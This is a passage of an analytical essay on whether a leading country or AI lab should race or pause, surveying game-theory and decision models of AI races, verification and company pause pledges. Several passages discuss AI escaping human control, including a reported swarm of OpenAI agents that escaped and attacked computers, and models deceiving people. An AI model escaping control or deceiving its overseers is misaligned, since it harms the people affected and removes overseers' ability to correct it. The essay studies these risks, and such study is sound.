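Bauschard doubts that Amodei has shown a lost lead to be permanent. He agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but he points out that different countries could lead in models, cyber defence, robotics and the use of AI in factories. A lead in models may last only until the next release, and drones require minerals, energy, factories and military units as well as software. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of warning that AI could escape human control and then assuming, when he discusses China, that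 AI will obey the state. That charge isn't quite fair, since Amodei's passage about China mentions the alignment risks first. Bauschard's doubt about permanence is harder to answer, because the 30-point score in the example applies to a lead that is lost for good.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives a reason to think the United States could recover if it fell behind. Parrack puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. At that speed, the American laboratory would gain 0.9 months on its rival every month and could make up a six-month deficit in about seven months.

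This calculation fails if export controls stop working, or if the rival's better models speed up its research more than American hardware speeds up American research. Still, it makes losing a lead in models look much less permanent for a country that keeps a large lead in hardware.

### The lead as a reserve of time

A company that is seven months ahead of its rival, unlike one that is level, can also stop to deal with a dangerous discovery and still be in front when it resumes. Someone who worries about loss of control might therefore want to race now so that the leader can pause later, when models are more dangerous and researchers can learn more from them.

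Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a related case for enlarging the lead. Anthropic thinks the United States may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models. That would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for frontier AI. In a neck-and-neck race, companies would feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic adds that the opportunity may not last long. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that in September Amodei urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible".

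Those proposals would enlarge the lead mainly by slowing China down. They don't require American laboratories to hurry, so they add little to the danger that an American system escapes control. Anthropic's argument therefore supports chip controls more strongly than it supports racing.

Racing is a less reliable way to gain time. By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese companies win back half of the present lead. If they did the same with each new month, an American laboratory would have to gain two months to keep one, and it could lose that one to theft. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can steal a finished model or the methods behind it, and says that frontier laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a state. A slower pace would give them time to improve their security, so giving up part of the lead could protect the rest.

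Holding a large lead can be dangerous too. Bauschard warns that China could think its chance to act is running out and attack. A lead kept in reserve is also useless if the leader never uses it. A government that won't give up one month of its lead today, because any month might be decisive, will probably have the same reason to refuse next year.

Amodei thinks developers should now start taking extra time for alignment work. When people called for a pause in 2023, he saw little sense in it because he didn't know what anyone would do with the time. Models were too weak to act coherently on their own or to deceive people in significant ways, so studying their alignment seemed to him like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models can do these things, so researchers can learn a great deal from how they go wrong. Amodei believes that one or two extra years before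 models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, if developers use them for alignment work.

He also thinks little time is left. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that escaped OpenAI's control could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

But Amodei would have democracies slow down only by as much as they are ahead, and their present lead of about seven months is shorter than the year or two he wants. Anthropic hopes for a lead that long in 2028, but by Amodei's own estimate serious danger may arrive before then. An American slowdown might also slow China, which would make the lead last longer. Otherwise the extra time would have to come from an agreement with China, or from taking a bigger risk with the lead than Amodei says he would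 accept.

Parrack suggests that a steadier pace might use up less of the lead than it appears to, because haste also causes delays. OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. If a steadier pace prevented such setbacks, it might take no longer overall. This is plausible, but one company's setbacks are weak evidence for it.

### What makes waiting worthwhile

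Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has option value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting and can still act on it. The wait also has to be able to end, because otherwise the leader has in effect committed itself to restraint.

Governments may find it hardest to act in time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to respond, long enough for AI to go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If researchers make an alarming discovery during a seven-month wait and lawmakers take two years to respond, the wait will have achieved little.

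Amodei says that his company, Anthropic, at first supported measures that "preserve optionality", such as laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests. Nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. He now wants binding rules, including compulsory tests by outsiders and a government power to block unsafe models, and fears that the first steps towards them are at least a year late. He mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Waiting for evidence before regulating keeps open the choice of which rules to adopt, but gradually reduces the chance of managing the technology's effects easily. A government could shorten the delay by deciding in advance which evidence would trigger which restrictions.

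A pause is harder to end safely if computing power accumulates while it lasts, and chip factories keep running when laboratories stop training new models. If the available compute doubled every year, to use an invented rate, a laboratory that resumed after two years could train its next model with four times as much. Capabilities might then jump past anything researchers had studied during the pause, making what they had learned less useful. In the example, if this jump lowered the score for racing late from 80 to 70, waiting would be worth 65 points instead of 70, and the highest tolerable risk to the lead would fall from 25 percent to 14.

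Parrack's version of pacing has this weakness too. It limits the compute that laboratories spend on research but lets them keep serving customers, so they could move the chips used for customers back to research on the day the limit ended. A regulator can reduce the danger by raising the limit in steps and allowing time to study the models each step produces. The objection is therefore stronger against a complete stop that ends suddenly than against pacing.

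A pause can also become permanent. If officials demand proof that more capable AI is safe, research may never satisfy them, and industries that fear competition from AI will have a reason to keep the restrictions in place. The damage depends on what becomes permanent. If it is slow development, worth 60 in the example, the leader is no worse off than if it had chosen restraint at the start.

A world that never gets advanced AI would score only 3 on Bostrom's measure, the same as ordinary life today. If a pause had a chance s of becoming permanent, and there were no other risk, waiting would be worth 70 × (1 − s) + 3 × s, which is less than 60 once s exceeds 15 percent. Many people will reject the scale behind this figure, but anyone who accepts the scale has good reason to ask how a pause will end before agreeing to start one. An expiry date would help, since supporters would have to argue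 for renewing the pause, but it could also end the pause before researchers had learned anything.

### When people learn only by building

If people can learn about a danger only by creating it, they learn nothing about it by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 paper distinguishes information that development produces from information that people can get without it. Biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting it down, but an oil company has to drill to find out how much oil lies under the sea. The case for some development is stronger when only development produces the information.

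How much to develop is a separate question. An oil company may learn most of what it needs to know from a few exploratory wells, and little more from a whole oil field. Similarly, a laboratory that needs a stronger model to study doesn't necessarily need the strongest one it can build, or need to build it as fast as possible.

If Amodei's comparison with bacteria is right, researchers in 2023 had to build stronger models to learn about dangerous AI, but they can now learn by studying the models they already have. New kinds of failure may appear only in more capable systems, though, so what researchers can learn from any one generation is probably limited.

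The example can also show how much risk is acceptable in building the next generation of AI. Suppose researchers can find out whether alignment is easy only by building that generation, with a chance h of losing control in the process, an outcome that scores 0. If everything else stays the same, building it is worth 70 × (1 − h), which beats a commitment to restraint only if h is below about 14 percent. If the evidence from the new model were right only 80 percent of the time, h would have to be below about 6 percent.

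Two economic models of how quickly businesses should adopt AI reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about learning. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) models a technology that raises productivity growth in many industries but might prove disastrous through misuse. Some industries that adopt it may be unable to switch back. Society learns about the danger over time, and no faster if more firms use the technology. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to adopt gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later.

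Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth calls for slower adoption. A more productive technology can do more harm, so it is more valuable to learn about the danger before depending on it. Firms that don't bear all of the damage adopt the technology inefficiently, and a rule that treats every industry alike helps but generally doesn't fully correct this.

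In *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2025) assumes that regulators learn about harms from real-world use, so slow adoption delays the discovery of harms as well as the benefits. Gans finds that this generally favours faster adoption, because regulators can then find and respond to problems sooner, and that the case is stronger when society can reverse the adoption.

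The right assumption depends on the harm. Widespread use is a good way to discover fraud, bad medical advice or unreliable software, because these problems occur often and people can correct them. But if widespread use led to an AI system escaping control for good, nobody could use the lesson. The attack by OpenAI's agents taught developers a lot, but a more capable swarm might have left them no chance to use what they learned.

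A leader can slow the development of AI without slowing its adoption. It can use existing models widely, and gain the kind of learning Gans describes, while holding back work on more capable ones. This is how Parrack defines pacing. Faults that appear only in stronger models would still go unnoticed, so the leader would eventually have to build one. It would learn most safely from a model still too weak to do permanent damage if it failed.

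## Allowing for how the rival responds

A leader's decision may change what the rival does, even though it doesn't change how hard alignment is. A rival that sees the leader racing may speed up. One that sees the leader hold back may slow down too, or it may keep racing and cause the catastrophe that the leader was trying to prevent. The regrets calculated so far don't account for these responses.

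Suppose any developer that races has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. If two developers race and their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.85², or about 28 percent. A leader that pauses alone cuts this to 15 percent. But both developers may rely on the same faulty methods, so that if both race, either both lose control or neither does. The chance of an accident is then 15 percent whether one races or both do, so pausing alone doesn't reduce it.

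The rival's response also changes the size of each mistake. In the running example with hard alignment, racing scores 25 and restraint scores 60, so racing has a regret of 35. But restraint scores 60 only if no rival loses control. If the rival races on with the same 70 percent chance of disaster, restraint scores at most 0.3 × 60 = 18. That is less than racing's 25, so racing has no regret and restraint becomes the mistake.

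Let q be the chance that the rival also holds back if the leader does. When alignment is hard, restraint is worth 60q + 18(1 − q), so the regret of racing is 42q − 7. When alignment is easy, the regret of restraint is still 25. The two regrets are equal when q is about 76 percent, so a leader using minimax regret should hold back only if it thinks q is higher than that. The same threshold applies to a leader that maximizes expected value and thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard.

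Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help to explain what q depends on.

### Why racers cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

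A team that takes slightly fewer precautions is more likely to win, but its victory is more dangerous. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, these effects balance. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each team chooses

s = µ / (e × n)

or full safety if this is above 1. Here n is the number of teams, and µ is the range of possible capability, compared with the boost a team gets from dropping every precaution. With two teams, µ = 1 and full enmity, s is one half, and so is the chance of disaster. If enmity falls by half, both teams take full precautions.

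The formulas for what teams know about one another give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. Each team is then less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous.

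Information about capability usually adds danger because teams can see when cutting corners would be worth the risk. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, e. A leader that is only just ahead therefore drops nearly all its precautions. With low enmity and a small µ, for instance, it can instead be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

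This is a warning about publishing who is ahead, but it isn't an argument against inspections. Teams in the model choose once and can't make agreements, so they have no use for inspections that would show whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

### Four situations for two states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, extend this approach to two states that can either race or pause. Their preprint uses four variables:

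- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much worse a safe defeat is than a safe victory.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, uses the value of a safe victory as its unit and can be larger than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ (sigma), describes doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas, a higher σ makes capability matter less to who wins.

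A state gets 1 for a safe victory, 1 − W for a safe defeat and −C for a disaster. A state that pauses is slower but can still win, and if it does, its AI poses no risk of disaster. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster. Only the winner's choice affects the risk, so if both states race, the total risk is 15 percent, not 28. If the two states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, a racer beats a pausing rival about 82 percent of the time. So if one state pauses while the other races, the total risk falls only from 15 percent to about 12.

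Roussel and colleagues chose 15 percent after reviewing surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent, while 38 to 51 percent of researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of disasters on that scale. These figures describe the danger of advanced AI in general, not how much of it a pause would remove. The model assumes a pause would remove all of it.

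Each state has two thresholds. Let L be its chance of losing when both states make the same choice, and let B = 0.15/σ be the boost from racing. A state pauses in response to a pause if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−B)) × L − 1

and pauses even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (exp(B) − 1) × L − 1

When the states are level, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. The table compares this case with that of a frontrunner that has a 90 percent chance of winning. It also converts C into D, the points lost to defeat on the scale from 0 to 100, using D = 100 × W / (1 + C).

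| Situation | Level race | Frontrunner with a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption: both race | C below 1.6 (D above 39) | C below 1.0 (D above 51) |
| Trust: both race or both pause | C from 1.6 to 8.9 (D from 10 to 39) | Does not occur |
| Subversion: the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | C from 1.0 to 3.7 (D from 21 to 51) |
| Safe Harmony: both pause | C above 8.9 (D below 10) | C above 3.7 (D below 21) |

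The disagreement over how bad defeat would be therefore affects the rival's choice as well as the leader's. If two evenly matched states both expected defeat to bring permanent repression that halved the value of life, a loss of 50 points, they would race. Both would pause if they expected the repression to end after 50 years, a loss of 2 points.

Several changes could move the states into a safer situation. Sharing AI's benefits with the loser might lower W, and in a level race, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ reduces them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then improves a state's chances less. A larger lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause but gives the laggard more reason to race, since cutting corners is its best hope of winning.

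The answer also depends heavily on the 15 percent risk from racing. If racing gave the same boost but carried a 5 percent risk, C would have to reach about 6.8 for a mutual pause between two evenly matched states to be stable.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments see C as rising, which would make a mutual pause more likely. They cite warnings by researchers, polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley summit. These are better evidence of public worry than of what governments would give up. The Trump administration's opposition to a slowdown is evidence against their view.

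### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. A promise to hold back is worthless unless something punishes cheating. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. A country's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any country that pauses alone becomes less secure. But the formula has no term for a disaster, so the model shows what countries would do if they ignored the danger of losing control, which is the point in dispute.

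Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race is a trust dilemma instead, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, both sides get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps these last two figures, which would make restraint the better choice even against a racer and contradict their text.)

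A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q expects a payoff of 10q from restraint and 2q + (1 − q) from racing. Restraint is better if q is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. That is far below the 76 percent in the running example, because Katzke and Futerman value mutual restraint so much more than any alternative. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, q would have to be above 50 percent.

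They justify the high value by accepting the main premise of people who want to race, that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival about to lose the race might attack data centres or chip factories. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. An AI that could defeat a superpower would also be extremely dangerous to the country that built it if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people who commanded it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

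The first two arguments are hard to dismiss for anyone who believes in such a decisive advantage. The third is weaker as a prediction of what governments will do, because a ruler who expects to control the AI may see concentrated power as a benefit.

Katzke and Futerman accept that racing can still be rational. Suppose the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of disaster, but that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, with a result just as bad for America. A government that cares only about survival will build it. An agreement that lowered the chance of China building it below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

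Verification, which means checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, could reassure each state that its rival isn't cheating. It needn't be perfect in a trust dilemma, because a state cheats only if it thinks the other is cheating. But inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see military secrets, and the political scientists Coe and Vaynman think this is the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman expect less trouble with superintelligence, because a project would need huge data centres that are visible from outside, and states could keep them separate from military computers. They admit this would change if developers learned to train such systems across many smaller sites or with much less computing power. Seeing a data centre from outside also doesn't show what is running inside it.

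### How far competition pushes the frontier

In the models so far, each side chooses once. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that decide continuously whether to keep improving their technology. Each improves at the same speed until it stops for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The more advanced technology determines the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster ends both firms' profits. The hazard disappears once both firms have stopped.

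Two firms that are level reach their stopping point when

proportional gain in profit from going further ≤ hazard

with the rival's technology held still. For example, if another month of progress would raise all future profits by 2 percent but carries a 3 percent chance of disaster, a firm should stop if its rival does. If the chance is only 1 percent, it should carry on even if its rival is about to stop.

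When each firm can see immediately what the other does, neither goes beyond this point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it stop and have no reason to continue. Each firm will still go at least as far as it would have if its rival had never started.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms compete for shares of a market. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 40 percent per unit of time. If the firms split the market equally whatever they do, they stop after about 1 unit, when the hazard is 0.3. If better technology wins a larger share, they stop at some point between about 1.9 and 3.5 units, and by the later time the hazard is 0.8. Competition can therefore make firms accept more than two and a half times the hazard they would otherwise accept.

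In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms stop sooner when the technology is more dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the opposite for races where the winner takes nearly everything. There, a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which firms deploy AI as fast as possible, even when they expect to lose by doing so. The results probably differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms still have a profitable business to protect if they stop, whereas the loser of a winner-takes-all race has little to protect.

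Fudenberg and Koh find something similar when the danger persists after both firms have stopped. Stopping then only keeps the danger from growing, so a severe but steady danger can't end the race. Firms that already face a high risk have less future profit to protect, which makes them more willing to increase that risk.

A leader in AI can also restart after a pause, which changes the result again. The threat to resume racing could persuade a rival to stop earlier, but it could also sustain a race beyond the upper limit. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can choose any speed from a pause to full racing while safety research advances steadily. Evenly matched firms pause if their technology is only a little beyond what is safe, but race if it is far beyond. Each further step adds no more to the hazard than the one before, which may be why stopping seems less worthwhile to firms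 that have already gone far. If this is right, rivals will find it easier to agree on a slower pace before they have gone far beyond what they can control.

### Slow news and low trust

A firm that stops takes a bigger risk if its rival doesn't find out for a while, because in the meantime the rival gets ahead and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh show that if this delay is long enough, two rational firms may race until disaster because each expects the other to do so. They may also both stop, depending on what each expects. When firms find out sooner, every equilibrium eventually ends in a stop, though each firm would rather stop second. Shortening the delay further then reduces how far the firms overshoot.

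Trust matters even more. Suppose each firm fears that the other will never stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm gets 10 if both stop at once, about 1.2 if both race forever, and about 0.7 if it stops and its rival never does.

If a firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, faster news makes matters worse at first. When news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, the firms can agree to stop on the same day. Either could cheat by continuing until it sees that the other has stopped, but slow news makes cheating dangerous because the hazard continues while the cheater waits.

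When the delay falls below 2.3 units, waiting for proof becomes safer than trusting the agreement. Both firms then wait, so neither stops, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6 units, because a rational rival will then learn of it and follow almost at once.

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undermine an agreement that depended on both sides stopping together, unless trust is high enough for a firm to gain by stopping first. The model supports fast verification and efforts to convince each side that the other will stop. This is also why *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is a useful warning to negotiators. In that paper's model, verifying research slows the race during development but creates instability when one side is close to breaking out with a finished system.

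### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies say they face this problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said "I think so" when asked if he would support a pause that every competitor joined. Fudenberg and Koh quote Amodei, who agreed that this would be better for the world but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

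A month later, Anthropic weakened its own promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous AI capabilities. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

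This resembles the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. The change is defensible if a lone pause would just let a more careless company take over. But if every company adopted the same rule, none would pause in a close race, even if they all thought continuing was too dangerous. A promise to pause if competitors do would suit a trust dilemma better, because it protects the company while giving its rivals a reason to stop.

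Companies also sometimes do more than they have promised. Anthropic later delayed its next training run without any binding agreement from its rivals to slow down.

### Can a leader keep its rival from racing?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for racing before arguing against it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work. Supporters of racing assume that someone can build AGI soon, that controlling it would allow one country to dominate the others, that a country's security depends on who gets it first, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. They add that AGI would bring enormous benefits, that researchers need advanced models to study alignment and help solve it, and that recursive self-improvement is a reason to lead early.

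Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that alignment would remove only one of several dangers. People could still misuse an obedient AI to seize power, a frightened rival could start a war, and societies could collapse under rapid disruption or gradually hand control to machines. Laws and institutions take time to adapt to such dangers, however good the technology becomes.

They also deny that racing helps safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests that reveal a dangerous system are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. This is a good answer to the claim that alignment research needs stronger models, since a slower developer still gets them eventually.

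Finally, they doubt that winning would bring lasting dominance, because rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. They represent their argument with payoffs to one country, in which the order matters more than the exact numbers:

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The case for racing** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **After counting the dangers of a race** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
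| **After doubting that victory brings dominance** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. In the last row, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. With these payoffs, a country that has any doubt that its rival will hold back, and no influence over the rival's choice, should race.

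Their case therefore depends on the leader's choice influencing the rival's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival holds back 70 percent of the time if the leader does, but only 10 percent of the time if the leader races. Using the last row, restraint is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, and racing is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. Restraint is now clearly better, although the payoffs haven't changed.

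Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such influence is realistic because racing leads a rival to conclude that it is in danger and that mutual restraint is hopeless. They argued in 2025 that no real race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies published their models. They also cite a study that found no good evidence of China pursuing an AGI race.

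Opponents can point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion in investment. One company's ambition doesn't prove that its government is racing, but Alibaba could develop a dangerous capability without the government's help. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, the situation many advocates of racing believe their country is in.

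A leader could also try to stop its rival by threatening it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. That might buy time, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that it could become unstable. If AI projects became well protected against hacking, missiles would be the only credible threat left, and a false report about a rival's data centre could start a war. They prefer agreements on safety rules and joint work on verification, but concede that deterrence may be worth considering if a catastrophe seems close.

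### When the two sides see different dangers

All these calculations assume that the players know things real leaders don't. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms know exactly how the hazard grows. If both firms in the market example underestimated it by half, the upper limit would rise from 3.5 units to 5.2, and the true hazard at that limit would rise from 0.8 to 1.6. Monitoring each other better wouldn't correct the mistake, because each firm would be watching a rival that had made the same one.

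The models also treat a state as one person with one aim. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president's party wants to win the next election, so it may care more about short-term results than about the country's survival decades later. Laboratories, generals and investors have aims of their own. A government might sincerely want a pause and still fail to impose one, which would make its promises less credible to a rival.

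Most of the models also assume that both sides see the same costs. Suppose two evenly matched states in Roussel and colleagues' model disagree about C. One estimates it at 5 and would pause if its rival did, but the other estimates it at 1 and races regardless, so both race. If the first state raised its own estimate to 10, it would pause alone, leaving its rival with an 82 percent chance of winning and total risk at about 12 percent. If it instead persuaded its rival to raise its estimate from 1 to 5, both could pause. A cautious leader may therefore achieve more by sharing convincing evidence of the danger than by becoming more cautious itself.

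## Deciding how long to hold back

A leader that is confident its rival will respond well to restraint still has to decide how long to hold back. Restraint could mean three months of tests on a new model or a ten-year halt, and a good argument for one may not justify the other. The right length depends on how fast the extra time makes AI safer and on what could go wrong in the meantime.

### When another year is worth the wait

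Suppose a leader could launch superintelligence at any time. Let x be the chance that the launch ends in disaster, and m the chance per year of some other disaster that a successful launch would have prevented. Waiting lowers x because safety research continues, but it exposes everyone to m. The chance that all goes well is the chance of getting through the wait, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds, which is 1 − x. Another year therefore helps if it raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than m:

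(yearly fall in x) / (1 − x) > m

This result comes from a minimal model that Damon Binder published in 2021 and that Bostrom cites. People sometimes shorten it to "wait while AI risk is falling faster than other risks add up", which is right only if both are measured in percentage points. If x is 1 percent and falls by a tenth in a year, the leader gains only 0.1 percentage points, which wouldn't justify a background risk of 0.5 percent.

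If safety research removes a fixed share r of the remaining risk each year, the leader should wait until x falls to about m/(m + r). The starting risk affects how long the leader should wait, but not how much risk to accept at the end.

The following example uses invented numbers. A launch today has a 20 percent chance of disaster, safety research removes a quarter of the remaining risk every year, and the background risk is 1 percent a year.

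| Years waited | Risk at launch | Chance of getting through the wait | Chance that all goes well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 11.3% | 98.0% | 87.0% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 96.1% | 90.0% |
| 6 | 3.6% | 94.1% | 90.8% |
| 8 | 2.0% | 92.3% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 90.4% | 89.4% |

The best wait is six years. Most of the gain from waiting comes early, so launching two years too soon or too late lowers the chance of success by less than one percentage point, while launching immediately lowers it by almost 11.

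The choice of m matters much more than those two years. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) counts only dangers to humanity as a whole. It estimates that a year's delay would lower AI risk by about 1 percent and add only 0.0001 percent of risk from natural disasters. With m at 0.0001 percent, the best wait in the example is 38 years. A government would probably also count the danger that a rival gains a durable advantage during the wait. If that raised m to 5 percent, the best wait would be one year, and above about 6 percent the leader should launch at once, despite the 20 percent risk. These figures treat defeat as being as bad as extinction. If defeat is only half as bad, a 12 percent yearly chance of it has roughly the same effect as a 6 percent chance of extinction.

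So two leaders who agree completely about AI safety can choose waits that are decades apart because they count different dangers.

### Why fast and slow progress both favour an early launch

The danger of waiting in Bostrom's timing models is ordinary death. His go/no-go test, with its 97 percent cut-off, offered only a launch now or never. Here the leader picks the date. People die at 2.5 percent a year until the launch and at 0.07 percent a year after a successful one, and safety research lowers the launch risk by a fixed percentage each year. These are some of the waits that maximize life expectancy in Bostrom's simplest version:

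| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | None | None | None | None |
| **1%** | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| **10%** | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| **50%** | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| **90%** | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the column for a 50 percent risk, the wait is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. When research lowers the risk by only 1 percent a year, a year's wait reduces it from 50 percent to 49.5. Meanwhile 2.5 percent of people die, half of whom would have survived if the leader had launched. The loss is greater than the gain, so launching at once is better in Bostrom's model. When research lowers the risk by 90 percent a year, waiting is very worthwhile, but only for a year or two, because hardly any risk is left after that.

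In Bostrom's model, a lot of risk remains at launch. With progress of 10 percent a year, the best time to launch under his formula is when the risk is down to about 19 percent, however high it was at first.

That figure is sensitive to the death rate. If we replace Bostrom's 2.5 percent with the actual rate of about 0.75 percent a year, the same formula implies waiting until the risk falls to about 6 percent. At a starting risk of 20 percent, the wait grows from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Bostrom's conclusion that most waits should be short therefore depends a good deal on his simplified death rate.

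The advice is even less stable when safety research progresses slowly. With a starting risk of 80 percent and progress of 0.1 percent a year, the best choice in the simple model is to launch immediately. When Bostrom discounts future years by 3 percent, the best wait becomes 612 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it drops to 122 years. Safety research achieves so little in this case that the leader is effectively choosing between launching now and never launching, and that choice depends mainly on how much people value extra centuries of life. With progress of 50 percent a year, the same changes move the best wait by months at most.

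### A short pause at the end

Safety research may not progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because researchers can then study that system instead of its weaker predecessors and use its abilities in their work. He expects progress to slow later as they run out of easy problems.

In one of his scenarios, that moment is five years away, and risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. Once the system exists, risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five more years, and 2 percent after that. The best pause before launching is 3.6 months if the risk today is 5 percent, about nine months if it is 20 percent, and 1.3 years if it is 50 percent. At these rates, the leader in the last case launches with a risk of about 20 percent.

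Pauses of exactly 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur across very different scenarios in Bostrom's results because those are the points at which he assumes safety progress slows down. His models support the leader pausing when safety research is most productive. But the length of the pause depends largely on his assumptions, and nobody has observed how fast safety research progresses on a system that doesn't exist yet.

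Bostrom also considers a leader who can shorten the years before the system exists. If the risk today is 50 percent, the best plan in the same scenario is to skip all five of those years, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years earlier than planned. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His is the most careful argument for racing now and pausing later, and it gives a good reason to avoid using up all the available delay too soon.

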